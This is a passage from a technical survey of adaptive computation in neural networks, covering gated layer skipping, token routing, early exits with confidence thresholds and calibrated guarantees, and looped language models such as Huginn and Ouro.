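This kind of soft gate shortens the effective reasoning but saves no computation, because MAC has to compute the candidate m′ in full before weighting it by 0.1.

### Why a yes-or-no choice blocks gradients

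A hard gate outputs 0 or 1, and on a 0 the network never runs the step. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *SkipNet*, put such gates into residual networks, image classifiers in which each block adds its output to its input. Later blocks can usually still work with the state when a block is missing. The rule is

new state = G × F(x) + (1 − G) × x,

where x is the current state, F(x) is the result of running the block, and G is 0 or 1. The gate averages the state over all positions in the image and passes it to a tiny recurrent network, which all the gates share and which carries information from one gate to the next. It costs about 0.04% as much as a block.

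These gates are hard to train. Suppose x is 4, F(x) is 10, and the gate rounds a score S to get G. The output is 4 at S = 0.40 and still 4 at S = 0.41, but it jumps to 10 at S = 0.50. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so it gives gradient descent no direction in which to move S.

The obvious remedy, training with the unrounded score as MAC does and rounding only afterwards, worked badly for SkipNet. A 38-layer SkipNet trained this way scored 66.7% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, while one trained with rounding scored 90.8% with similar computation. The layers in the first network had learned to work with blends, which rounding then removed. *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* (2026) nevertheless uses soft gates in training and a hard threshold afterwards. It starts each gate's output at about 0.27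 so that the model does not learn to halt everything before its layers are useful.

A straight-through estimate rounds S to G = 0 or 1 when the network runs, but computes the gradient as if G = S. In the example, the output appears to rise by F(x) − x = 6 for each unit of S, so training raises S if a higher output would reduce the loss. This slope belongs to a different function from the one the network computes. Finding it also requires F(x), so training has to run the blocks that the gate would skip.

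Gumbel noise adds randomness, so that training tries both options. For a two-way choice, the gate's raw score a becomes

soft choice = σ((a + ln(u / (1 − u))) / T),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1 and T is a setting called the temperature. If the gate should run the block with probability 0.7, a is 0.85, and the sum in the inner brackets is positive exactly when u is above 0.3, which happens in 70% of draws. With u at 0.2, the soft choice is 0.37 at a temperature of 1 and 0.005 at a temperature of 0.1, which is practically a skip. The formula is smooth, so gradients pass through it. Figurnov and colleagues relaxed their halting decisions in a similar way. Wang and colleagues argue that such methods often end up with poor skipping policies, partly because the soft choice only approximates the real one.

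Reinforcement learning methods such as REINFORCE need no slope through the gate, because they simply make successful random choices more likely. Wu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2017), in *BlockDrop*, used this reward:

R = 1 − (blocks used / total blocks)² if the answer is right, and −γ if it is wrong.

In a network of 54 blocks, a right answer receives a reward of 0.90 if it used 17 blocks and 0.75 if it used 27. Training compares the reward for each random draw with the reward for the configuration that is currently most probable under the gates. If the draw used 17 blocks and the most probable configuration used 27, and both gave the right answer, the difference is +0.15 and training makes the drawn choices more likely. The setting γ controls how heavily training penalises a mistake relative to wasted blocks.

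Reinforcement learning struggles early in training because almost no sampled set of gate decisions gives a good result. Wang and colleagues trained a SkipNet by reinforcement learning alone, and it reached about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing. They therefore trained with straight-through estimates first, then refined the gates with reinforcement learning, which cut computation by a further 10% or more. BlockDrop starts from a trained classifier. It first learns whether to skip the last block only, then adds one more block per training round, because 54 blocks allow 2⁵⁴ configurations.

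### What skipping saved on images

Wang and colleagues tuned their gates to keep accuracy within half a percentage point of the full network's. In the deepest networks, the gates cut computation by 30% on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories), 37% on CIFAR-100, 50% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

The largest of these savings, on SVHN, is the least informative about gates because most of the network's depth was unnecessary for every image. The full network had 152 layers and scored 98.1%, but an ordinary network with 38 layers scored 97.9%. ImageNet is a better test because reducing an ordinary network from 101 layers to 50 lowers its score by 1.2 points.

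BlockDrop makes all its choices before the classifier starts. A separate small network takes the image and outputs a keep-or-drop decision for every block, using 3% to 5% of the classifier's computation. On ImageNet, this saved 20% of the computation with accuracy unchanged at 76.4%. Wu, Nagarajan and colleagues also built a version that decides block by block. With the same accuracy and number of blocks as the all-at-once version, it took 29.1 milliseconds per image, compared with 10.9 for the all-at-once version and 24.1 for the full network. Deciding during the computation is in principle at least as good as deciding beforehand, as Moosa and colleagues argued for looped models, but the overhead of the decisions can cancel out the whole saving.

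The fixed baselines show how much choosing blocks separately for each image contributes to accuracy. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a 54-block network, first with the classifier's original weights and then after further training with blocks missing.

| Which blocks run | Weights untouched, about 20 blocks | After further training, about 17 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| The first ones | 13.3% | 71.3% |
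| A random selection | 14.5% | 90.1% |
| A selection spread evenly over the network | 13.0% | 92.7% |
| BlockDrop's choice for each image | 75.4% | 93.6% |
| All 54 | 93.2% | 93.2% |

If the network's weights stay fixed, the blocks to keep must be chosen carefully. After further training with blocks missing, keeping the same evenly spaced blocks for every image comes within a percentage point of the accuracy of BlockDrop, which chooses blocks for each image. On CIFAR-100, the harder task, the gap after further training is larger, with BlockDrop at 73.7% and the fixed selection at 69.9%. Choosing blocks for each image seems to help more when the network can skip fewer blocks without losing accuracy.

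### A fixed budget for each block of a transformer

In a language model, the natural unit for a gate is the token. If the gate chooses freely for each token, the amount of computation becomes unpredictable, which current hardware handles poorly. *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by fixing in advance how many tokens each block processes.

Before a block, a router (a gate that directs tokens) multiplies each token's hidden state by a trained vector to get a score r. The k tokens with the highest scores go through the block, both its attention part and its feedforward part, and the rest bypass it:

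new xᵢ = xᵢ + rᵢ × f(selected tokens)ᵢ for the top k, and new xᵢ = xᵢ for the rest.

The score multiplies the block's output, so it affects the prediction smoothly and ordinary gradient descent can train it. But as with ACT's last step, the prediction loss gives no direct evidence about the path the model didn't take, because the score r of a token outside the top k isn't used in the calculation.

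In the best setting, every other block processed only 256 of 2,048 tokens, or 12.5%, and the blocks in between processed all of them, so the average token went through 56% of the blocks. Putting routers in every block worked less well, as did processing less than 12.5% of the tokens. When Raposo and colleagues replaced the router's scores with random numbers, the model did far worse than an ordinary transformer, so the savings depend on which tokens the router picks.

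For the same total training computation, a routed model with 220 million parameters slightly outperformed the best ordinary model of the same size. Each of its training steps ran more than 60% faster, so it could fit more steps into the same budget. Other variants matched the ordinary model's loss with around half the computation per pass. The largest models had 3 billion parameters.

The budget is also a limitation because every text of a given length gets the same total computation. The router can move steps from an easy token to a hard one, but not from an easy text to a hard one. Skipping a token in a block also prevents later tokens from attending to it there, because the block's attention covers only the selected tokens. A token may therefore be worth processing because later ones need it, even if the word after it is easy to predict.

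Choosing the top k tokens also causes a problem during generation, because whether a token is chosen can depend on later tokens. Suppose k is 2 and the scores of four successive tokens are 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. The third token is in the top two of the first three, but drops out when the fourth arrives. The model can rank all four during training, when the whole text is available, but during generation it has to process the third token before the fourth exists.

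Raposo and colleagues tried two solutions. The first adds a term to the training loss that pushes σ(r) above 0.5 for tokens in the top k and below 0.5 for the others. The model can then compare each token's score with 0.5 without looking at later tokens. Adding this term worsened the main training objective by 0.2% to 0.3%. The second trains a small separate predictor of whether a token will make the top k, without changing the rest of the model. Its predictions were right 97% to 99% of the time, compared with 87.5% for always predicting "not selected". Switching to the predictor barely affected performance on 256,000 held-out sequences. The budget becomes approximate during generation, because nothing forces exactly 12.5% of the scores above the threshold.

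### Routers for repeated layers

Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Recursions*, apply the same idea to a looped model. All tokens go through a shared block once. A router then scores their hidden states and sends the highest-scoring tokens through the block again, and only those can qualify for a further pass. With a maximum of three passes, the shares are fixed so that all tokens get the first pass, two thirds get the second and one third get the third, for an average of two passes per token. As in Mixture-of-Depths, an extra loss term addresses the selection's dependence on later tokens.

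The table compares models that Bae and colleagues trained on the same 20 billion tokens. Accuracy is the average over six question-answering and language tasks.

| Model | Parameters | Training computation (10¹⁸ operations) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 315 million | 16.5 | 42.3% |
| Two passes for every token | 167 million | 16.5 | 42.6% |
| Up to two passes, routed | 167 million | 12.3 | 42.9% |
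| Three passes for every token | 118 million | 16.5 | 41.5% |
| Up to three passes, routed | 118 million | 11.0 | 41.8% |

Within each pair of looped models, routing saves between a quarter and a third of the computation without reducing accuracy. The differences in accuracy are too small to show that routing improves it. With four passes, the routed model generated text up to twice as fast as the ordinary model, but the quality was slightly worse. Part of the speedup comes from the way looped models can share a batch.

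A router that sets each token's number of passes in a single decision at the start did worse. With up to three passes and equal training computation, it scored 40.0%, compared with 42.6% for the step-by-step router. A model that gave every token three passes scored 41.5%, even with less training data. Part of the problem may be that the router sets the depth before the shared block has processed the token. Another part is that nothing stops the router from assigning most tokens the same depth. Training therefore needs a further penalty to spread tokens across depths, and even then they were poorly spread for nearly half of training. At the 135-million-parameter scale, the routed model also did worse than an ordinary transformer, but this gap closed in larger models.

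*Inner Thinking Transformer* (Chen, Shang and colleagues, 2025) uses routers to add steps rather than remove them. Every other layer runs once on all tokens, then up to three more times on the tokens with the highest scores. The layer multiplies the result of each pass by a trained vector specific to that pass, then adds up the results. As in Mixture-of-Depths, the score multiplies the output, so the ordinary language-modelling loss trains the router. Choosing tokens by their rank within a text again makes the choice depend on later tokens, which aren't available during generation.

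In the smallest model, with 162 million parameters, half the tokens went through each extra pass. Average accuracy on a set of standard tests rose from 40.4% to 42.1%, and computation rose by 75%. A looped model that sent every token through all the passes used 150% more computation than the original and reached only 40.7%, though it also did not sum the passes. In Chen and colleagues' own design, sending every token through every pass slightly worsened perplexity, from 10.25 to 10.44.

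Routing saves parameters. An ordinary model with 230 million parameters scored 41.8% and used less computation than the routed model with 162 million. Chen and colleagues report that computation increases by only about 19% for their two larger models, but the calculation that gives 75% for the smallest one should apply to them too. They tested no model above 466 million parameters. Adding up the passes also takes extra memory in training.

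### Skipping and repeating layers in a finished model

All these language models learned to skip or repeat layers during their main training. In *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025), Li, Li and Zhou asked whether an existing model could skip or repeat layers without any change to its weights, by running them in a different sequence for each input. The expanded 2026 version calls such a sequence a program of layers. Li and colleagues looked for programs with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out changes to the sequence and explores the promising ones more often.

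On the easiest of five levels of maths problems, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model running normally answered 37.7% correctly. The search found a program that gave the right answer for 45.3% of the problems when it could only skip layers, 55.0% when it could only repeat them and 85.0% when it could do both. Of the problems that the tested models already solved, 71.9% had a shorter program that also worked. Most programs were simple, with short runs of adjacent layers and at most one repeat of each.

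But the search checks each attempt against the correct answer, so these figures are oracle scores. Luck inflates them, especially because the search tries many programs for each problem. The search shows that a trained model can produce many right answers along unusual paths, but not that any method could pick those paths without the answer.

Li and colleagues train a predictor that divides the layers into runs of up to four and chooses whether to skip, keep or repeat each run. Its input is the question as encoded by a separate small language model. They report that it beats normal inference on maths benchmarks, often with fewer layers.

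*Dr.LLM* (Heakl, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) gives each layer its own small router. The router takes the hidden states from the layer below, averaged within each of eight stretches of the input, and chooses whether to skip the layer, run it once or run it twice. It decides once per input and keeps that choice for the whole answer.

The training avoids the gradient problem. Heakl and colleagues first ran a tree search that used the correct answers, and kept 4,000 programs that either corrected a wrong answer or preserved a right one with fewer layers. They then trained the routers to copy the choices in these programs, which is an ordinary classification task. The language model's weights stayed fixed, and training took under four hours on one graphics processor. About 90% of the choices in the examples are to run the layer once, so the loss gives extra weight to the rarer choices.

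On science questions and maths problems like those in the search, average accuracy across six models rose by 2.25 points. The average saving of five layers per example is small, because the count includes every layer run for every generated token. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on maths, accuracy rose from 35.2% to 38.6% and layer runs fell from 422 to 413, or 2%. In a separate timing test with 1,000 generated tokens, the routers cut the time by 15%, more than expected from these layer counts.

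On eight other benchmarks, accuracy fell by 0.85 points on average. The largest drop was on a set of exam questions, where a Qwen model fell from 54.2% to 49.4%. The routers also depend heavily on their input. When Heakl and colleagues gave them the model's initial word vectors instead of the current hidden states, accuracy on maths fell to 30.0%, below the 35.2% of the model without routers. Mixture-of-Recursions also performed worse with a poor gate than with none.

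Some of the improvement may have little to do with individual inputs. *MACRO* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) learns routes for a whole task. Its policy depends on the current layer, the previous moves and the remaining budget, but not on the question. It beat Dr.LLM by 7.2% on average and cut the search time from 14.8 hours to 1.6 hours per benchmark. If a route fitted to the task does better than a choice for each input, routers are probably learning, in part, that the standard order of layers is not the best for that task.

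The layers a model can skip also vary. Dr.LLM's routers mostly ran early layers once, skipped middle layers and repeated late ones. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found a different pattern in one model on one benchmark. Skipping layers after the 25th did little harm, repeating layers 18 to 22 helped, and skipping or repeating any run of layers that crossed layer 6 ruined accuracy. A router trained on one model is therefore unlikely to suit another.

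*Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026) combines routing with written reasoning. It fits programs of layers to worked examples and has the model answer directly in a single pass, with at most a few percent overhead. The model's confidence then determines whether it uses routing or writes out its reasoning.

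## Stopping when the prediction is confident or has settled

A network can also produce a provisional answer after an intermediate layer, compute a score from that answer or from the hidden state, and exit early if the score passes a threshold. This method needs no halting unit or trained gate, so the network doesn't have to learn when to stop, and an operator can adjust the threshold later without changing the weights. But the provisional answers must be good enough to use, which usually takes some training.

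### Reading an answer from an intermediate layer

The provisional answer comes from an output head, a component that uses a hidden state to compute a score for every possible answer. It then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. In a language model, the possible answers are all the tokens in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000.

A model's existing head rarely makes usable predictions from intermediate layers. Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, tested this halfway up a 24-layer Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. An early token counted as acceptable if it was among the top choices that make up 90% of the full model's probability. With the existing head, at most 1.4% of early tokens were acceptable. Kaplan then trained a single matrix to convert the intermediate state into a form the head can use, which raised the share to between 61% and 78%. Replacing the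 matrix with a small neural network barely improved the results, so the remaining errors are probably due to computation that the lower half of the model has not done yet.

Wei and colleagues found that their oracle could skip almost no layers in recent models. They used each model's own head without such translation, so their figures apply to unmodified models. They note that trained heads can improve early exits.

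### The signals

Most stopping rules use one of five signals. In the table, p₍₁₎ and p₍₂₎ are the largest and second-largest probabilities, q is the previous step's prediction, and hₙ is the hidden state after step *n*.

| Signal | Formula | Stop when it is |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | p₍₁₎ | high |
| Entropy | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ | low |
| Margin | p₍₁₎ − p₍₂₎ | high |
| Change in the prediction | Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) | low |
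| Movement of the hidden state | ‖hₙ − hₙ₋₁‖, or the angle between hₙ and hₙ₋₁ | low |

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability, and highest when all answers are equally likely. The change in the prediction is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which PonderNet also uses in its loss.

Suppose a question has six options. Prediction A is (0.55, 0.45, 0, 0, 0, 0) and prediction B is (0.50, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10).

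| | Prediction A | Prediction B |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Entropy | 0.69 | 1.50 |
| Margin | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Prediction A is more confident than B by top probability and entropy, but B is more confident by margin. A rule that stops when entropy is below 1 would stop on A and continue on B, while a rule that stops when the margin is above 0.3 would do the reverse. If the probabilities are accurate, A is slightly more likely to be right. But a small shift in the later layers could change A's top answer, whereas B's top answer is far ahead of every other answer.

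Suppose the layer before A made exactly the same prediction, and the layer before B predicted (0.40, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12). The change is then 0 for A and about 0.02 for B. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* reports that Geiping and colleagues stop a looped model once this change falls below 0.0005. That rule would stop on A, even though A is split almost evenly between two answers.

Other rules require the prediction to stay stable over several steps. The rule in *BERT Loses Patience* (2020) stops once successive layers have chosen the same answer a set number of times in a row, and *F-PABEE* (2023) requires the whole predicted distribution to change only slightly several times in a row. Le and colleagues also describe a second-order signal, which measures how much one update of the hidden state differs from the next. It is zero whenever the state keeps moving by the same amount in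 the same direction, so a low value can mean that the state is still changing steadily or that it has stopped changing.

The choice among top probability, entropy and margin seems to matter little for language models. Kaplan found that, at matched exit rates, the three signals gave shares of acceptable tokens within about two percentage points of one another. Similarity between the hidden states of adjacent layers takes less computation, but it picked tokens no better than chance. The other three signals need scores for the whole vocabulary. Computing those scores took the same computation as 9.2 layers in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, or 38% of the network, and 2.4 layers in a 7-billion-parameter model, or 8.5%. Looped models are the best place to compare these signals with trained gates, because both can control the same passes.

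### From image classifiers to translation

Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017) added one or two side branches to image classifiers in *BranchyNet*, which they first presented in 2016. Each branch ends in its own output head, and an image exits there if the entropy of the branch's prediction is below that branch's threshold. They trained all the exits together on a weighted sum of their losses. On handwritten digits, 94% of images exited at the first branch, and the network ran 4.7 times as fast on a graphics processor with accuracy unchanged at about 99.2%. Digits are easy to classify, though. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, 45% of images went all the way through a 110-layer network. The network ran 1.9 times as fast, but accuracy fell from 80.7% to 79.2%.

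In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) used exits to study how a network's prediction changes from layer to layer. They took ordinary image classifiers, froze the weights and trained six exits at points between 15% and 90% of the total computation. They call it "overthinking" when an exit gives the right answer before the network finishes. Overthinking is wasteful if the final answer is also right, and destructive if the final answer is wrong.

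One of the networks tested classified 59% of images correctly on a set with 200 classes. For 75% of the images, at least one exit or the final layer was right. This is an oracle score and includes some luck, but six random guesses among 200 classes would include the right one only 3% of the time. On the 16% of images that make up the difference, an earlier exit was right but the final layer was wrong. Across the networks and datasets tested, such cases made up to half of all errors. Some of these images contain distracting details. In one, the first exit classified a banana correctly, but the final layer focused on its exposed top and labeled it "ice cream".

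Stopping when the prediction is confident recovers little of the accuracy lost when a network reaches the right answer early and then changes it. Kaya and colleagues stopped at the first exit whose top probability passed a threshold, and the best threshold raised accuracy from 58.6% to only 60.4%. The right answers that the network later lost had an average probability of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other right answers, so most of them did not trigger an exit.

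Early exits worked much better against a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted during training. A small white square in the corner made one network classify 98% of images as dogs, even though its fourth exit got 87% of them right. Exiting early with a threshold of 0.8 raised accuracy on these images from 12% to 84%.

*Depth-Adaptive Transformer* applied confidence exits to translation, where every token can exit at a different depth. The decoder, the part of the model that writes the translation, has six blocks with an output head after each. From English to French, stopping on top probability matched a standard six-block model with an average of 2.5 blocks per token. But each check scores 44,000 possible tokens, and when those operations were counted, a trained halting unit did better. The thresholds came from trying 10,000 random combinations on validation data, which finds good settings but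 doesn't guarantee performance on new text.

### A threshold with a guarantee

*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (CALM; Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) showed how to choose a threshold that comes with a guarantee. The user picks a 0-to-1 measure of the difference between two texts, a tolerance δ for the average difference between the early-exit output and the full model's output, and an acceptable probability ε of exceeding that tolerance. Calibration then finds a threshold that meets these requirements.

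1. Collect *n* prompts of the kind that the model will receive, and generate the full model's output for each.
2. Set a high threshold, generate outputs with early exits, and compute their average difference Ê from the full outputs.
3. If Ê is below δ, compute p = e^(−2n(δ − Ê)²). This is an upper limit on the probability of measuring so small a difference by luck when the true average is above δ.
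4. If p is at most ε, accept the threshold and try a slightly lower one. At the first failure, stop and use the last threshold accepted. If even the first one fails, always run the full model.

The guarantee is

P( average difference on new prompts ≤ δ ) ≥ 1 − ε,

where the probability is over which prompts happened to be in the calibration set. Testing many thresholds would normally raise the chance that a bad one passes by luck. Going down in order avoids this when quality falls steadily with the threshold, because a bad threshold can win only if the first bad one on the way down passes, and that has a probability of at most ε.

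With δ at 0.1, ε at 0.05 and 1,000 prompts, a threshold passes if the measured difference is at most about 0.061. With 100 prompts, no threshold could pass by this formula, even if the early-exit outputs were identical to the full model's. Schuster and colleagues use a tighter bound in practice, which needs fewer prompts.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration prompts and the later ones are independent draws from the same distribution, so it no longer applies if users start asking for different things. It also covers only the average, so a δ of 0.1 would allow one output in ten to be completely different from the full model's if the rest were identical. The full model may also be wrong. A second version of the guarantee instead limits the increase in error, measured against reference answers, but it requires someone to supply those answers.

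Schuster and colleagues tested the method on a model with eight decoder layers, with ε at 0.05 and the margin as the main signal. For news summaries with δ at 0.1, the model used an average of 5.7 layers per token and generation was 1.4 times as fast. With δ at 0.25, the average fell to 2.6 layers and generation was 2.6 times as fast. When the signal was the similarity of successive hidden states, the model used nearly all eight layers at both values of δ. An oracle that exits at the first layer whose prediction matches the final layer's used an average of only 1.5 layers, with almost no loss of quality, so imperfect signals prevented most of the possible saving.

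They also made the threshold stricter at the start of a text, where a wrong token affects everything after it:

threshold for token t = 0.9λ + 0.1 × e^(−4t/N),

where N is the maximum length. With λ at 0.8, the threshold falls from 0.82 at the first token to 0.72 at the last. A single constant threshold gave much coarser control, and attempts to speed it up led to a sudden drop of more than ten points in similarity to the full output.

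Later work applies guarantees of this kind more widely. *Fast yet Safe* (2024) calibrates early-exit networks after training, without changing their weights. *SAFE-KD* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each exit of an image classifier and aims to control the error rate among the images that leave there. It assumes that the calibration and new examples are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. This is slightly weaker than assuming independent draws. *FlexEE* (2026) uses a simpler rule for language models. Each layer gets the lowest threshold at which 99% of the early predictions on a sample of text match the final layer's.

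### Confident and wrong

A threshold works only if wrong early answers tend to have low confidence. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) found that on a task with two possible answers, the fourth layer of BERT-large, a 24-layer language model, gave the wrong answer a probability above 0.7 on about 12% of examples. In *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024), an image classifier with a threshold of 0.75 exited at layer 5 with the wrong label for a plain picture of a snake. Confidence can also mislead in later layers. *BERT Loses Patience* found that entropy kept falling as more layers ran, which indicates rising confidence, but the error rate began to rise after the tenth layer.

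One remedy is to discount the confidence of early layers. *SpecBound* (2026) divides the scores at layer ℓ of L by a temperature,

T = 1 + α(1 − ℓ/L),

before turning them into probabilities. With α at 1, T is 1.75 at layer 8 of 32. If only two tokens are in contention and one has a probability of 0.90, this lowers it to 0.78, so it no longer passes a threshold of 0.8. The discount is the same for right and wrong answers, so it delays both. The method in *Two-dimensional early exit optimisation of LLM inference* (2026) instead adds up the margins for each class over several layers and sentences, and stops when one class's total is high enough. A single overconfident layer then does less damage, though successive layers build on the same hidden state and can easily share a mistake.

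Mistakes are more serious when a model generates text, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. Kaplan made a small Qwen model exit halfway through its layers for every token, and its text stayed coherent for only about eight tokens. Sending unconfident tokens through the remaining layers can prevent this if the confidence threshold is high enough. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model listed the key facts of short passages, the text stayed coherent at a threshold of 0.85 but became incoherent after about eight tokens at 0.7. Even fluent text can contain wrong answers. Kaplan gave 60 arithmetic problems to three models with an exit at half depth.

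| Model | Correct, full depth | Correct, threshold 0.7 | Correct, threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 60 | 10 | 11 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 60 | 12 | 34 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 60 | 28 | 40 |

In the 7-billion-parameter model at a threshold of 0.7, 87% of the early tokens were acceptable by Kaplan's measure, the highest share among seven kinds of text. The share is this high because perhaps five of the 200 tokens in a response carry the answer, and the rest are stock phrases that are easy to predict. Average token agreement with the full model is therefore very weak evidence that the answer is preserved. CALM compares whole outputs, but one wrong digit would also barely change a score based on shared words.

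### What training every exit does to the layers

Ordinary training scores only the final layer's prediction, so it doesn't directly train intermediate layers to predict the answer. In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) found that training a model on more text improved its final predictions but made predictions read from its middle layer drastically worse. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pythia, an open model with published training checkpoints. Its middle layers became less like its last layer as training went on. Tuning another model to follow instructions made it reach its final predictions at even later layers. Models thus tend to become less suited to early exits as their training improves, though Wei and colleagues also found that larger models usually have more opportunity to exit early.

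Adding a loss at every exit counters this, but each layer must then both predict the answer and prepare the state for later layers. In image classifiers, training for one goal can help with the other. When Kaya and colleagues trained the whole network together with its exits, the best exit reached 63.1% accuracy on the 200-class dataset, compared with 59.3% when the network's original weights were frozen and 58.6% for the original network.

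*Depth-Adaptive Transformer* shows a mild trade-off between translation quality at early and late exits. When all six exits had equal weight in the loss, the first exit scored 34.1 and the last 36.2 on German-to-English validation data, close to or better than separate models of those depths. Weights that favoured late exits changed these scores to 32.2 and 36.3, and weights that favoured early exits changed them to 34.7 and 35.8.

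Accuracy fell much more in a recent language model, Llama 3 8B, when Elhoushi and colleagues continued its training with a loss at its intermediate layers. The middle layer improved, with perplexity on Wikipedia falling from about 110,000 to 12. But accuracy at the last layer fell from 66.5% to 60.5% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and from 54.2% to 45.0% on school maths. The older Llama 2 7B lost about three points on MMLU and two on school maths. Elhoushi and colleagues suspect that accuracy fell more in Llama 3 because its middle layers' predictions were much worse to begin with, and suggest using their method from the start of training.

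### Later layers as a check on earlier ones

LayerSkip combines this training with a way to correct early mistakes. All layers share one output head. During training, the model skips layers at random, and it skips later ones more often so that it relies on them less. The loss gives more weight to later exits. It includes only some of the exits at each training step, because including all of them slowed training and reduced the last layer's accuracy.

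Even after this training, exiting early without a check works badly. When Llama 2 7B exited at layer 8 of 32 for every token, its score for news summaries fell from 0.079 to 0.012. Elhoushi and colleagues therefore treat the tokens from early exits as a draft. The first layers write several tokens one at a time, and the remaining layers then process them all at once to find what the full model would have chosen at each position. The model keeps the drafted tokens before the first disagreement, replaces the token there with the full model's choice, and starts a new draft. The check reuses the first layers' hidden states and cached results, so it doesn't repeat their work.

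Suppose the first 8 of 32 layers draft four tokens, and the check rejects the third. The model has then produced three tokens, two from the draft and one correction. Drafting takes 4 × 8 = 32 layer runs in sequence and the check takes another 24, for a total of 56, whereas ordinary generation would need 3 × 32 = 96. The total work is larger, because four positions go through all 32 layers and one of them is wasted. The method still saves time because the last 24 layers run on all four positions in parallel. Every token in the final text is still based on the full 32 layers of computation.

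With this check, the Llama 2 7B summaries scored 0.078, almost the same as at full depth, and generation was 1.86 times as fast. The later layers accepted 69% of the drafted tokens. Across models and tasks, the speedup ranged from 1.34 to 2.16 times. When the model always picks its most probable token, the check ensures the same output as the full retrained model. It doesn't reverse losses from retraining, such as the six points that Llama 3 lost on exam questions.

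LayerSkip drafts every token at the same depth, chosen in advance. SpecBound lets each drafted token exit at the first layer where its discounted confidence passes the threshold, so easy tokens take fewer layers to draft. *HiSpec* (2025) adds a check at a middle layer, which rejects bad drafts with little computation, and runs the last layer only once enough tokens have passed. The last layer still determines which tokens are kept, so the output is the same as the full model's.

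## Language models that loop the same layers

A looped language model runs the same block of transformer layers several times before it predicts the next token. Its depth can change at run time because the block's output has the same form as its input. After any loop, the model can run the hidden state through the block again or send it to the output head for a prediction, and neither choice needs new parameters.

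Training determines whether those predictions are any good. The model that Mishra and colleagues stopped after one of its two passes failed completely. The gains from looping also shrink as the loops add up. Saunshi and colleagues pretrained language models that run four layers between 1 and 12 times, and found that accuracy roughly followed

accuracy = α × log(depth) + β,

where α and β are constants for each type of task. By this formula, going from 6 loops to 12 raises accuracy only as much as going from one loop to two, though it takes six times as many extra loops. A model that could tell which tokens need the later loops would therefore save a lot of computation.

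### Huginn: random loop counts

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers, the prelude, turn the text into a representation e. A block R of four layers then runs r times, and two final layers, the coda C, turn the last state into a prediction:

s₀ = random numbers,

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, …, r,

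prediction = C(s_r).

The block receives e, the representation of the text, again at every loop, so information about the text remains available throughout. Starting the state from random numbers encourages the model to reach the same result from any starting point. With 32 loops, the model has 2 layers before the loop, 4 × 32 in it and 2 after, for a total depth of 132 layers.

During training, Geiping and colleagues drew the number of loops at random, with a mean of about 32. Most draws were below the mean, but a few were far above it. They scored only the prediction after the final loop and sent gradients back through only the last eight loops to limit memory use. Because the number of loops varied widely, the model had to produce usable predictions at many depths, without any gate.

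Two earlier attempts at training failed. In one, the hidden states of all tokens became nearly identical and learning stalled. In the other, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so it predicted as well with 1 loop as with 32. Training succeeded with a different arrangement of the normalization operations and a lower learning rate.

The finished model did. The table gives its accuracy on two sets of school science questions, where guessing scores about 25%.

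| Loops | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier questions | 34.9% | 57.2% | 66.1% | 68.4% | 69.9% |
| Harder questions | 24.1% | 23.0% | 32.5% | 34.4% | 38.2% |

The useful number of loops also rose with the amount of text the model had to take into account. On the harder questions, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no worked examples, after about 20 with one example, and after 32 with 25 to 50 examples.

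To isolate the effect of looping, Geiping and colleagues trained a twin that goes through the block only once. After 180 billion tokens of training, the twin solved about 2% of a set of school maths problems and the looped model about 10%. The two models have the same number of parameters, but the looped one uses more computation. By their estimate, training Huginn took nearly as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters would have. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found that when Huginn was kept from writing out its working on the same kind of maths problems, extra loops did not make up for it.

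Huginn, a looped model, stops once its prediction changes by less than 0.0005 between loops, although it was not trained to use this rule. It stopped earliest on high-school maths questions and took 3.5 more loops on average on questions about moral scenarios. On a test of conversation, it scored 5.56 with early stopping and 5.63 without. Starting each token from the previous token's final state, instead of from random numbers, saved another one or two loops. However, checking whether to stop requires extra computation, because each provisional prediction has to go through the coda's two layers and the output head, while the loop it might save has only four layers.

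### Ouro: an exit gate trained in two stages

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained the Ouro models on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as Huginn. Ouro has no prelude or coda and loops its whole stack of layers, 24 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 48 in the 2.6-billion one. Training began with eight loops but became unstable, so Zhu and colleagues reduced the number to four.

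With four loops, the Ouro models match ordinary models with two to three times as many parameters on most tests. But four passes through the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model take about as much computation as one pass through a model nearly four times its size. Looping therefore saves parameters, but it saves computation only if the model can often stop early.

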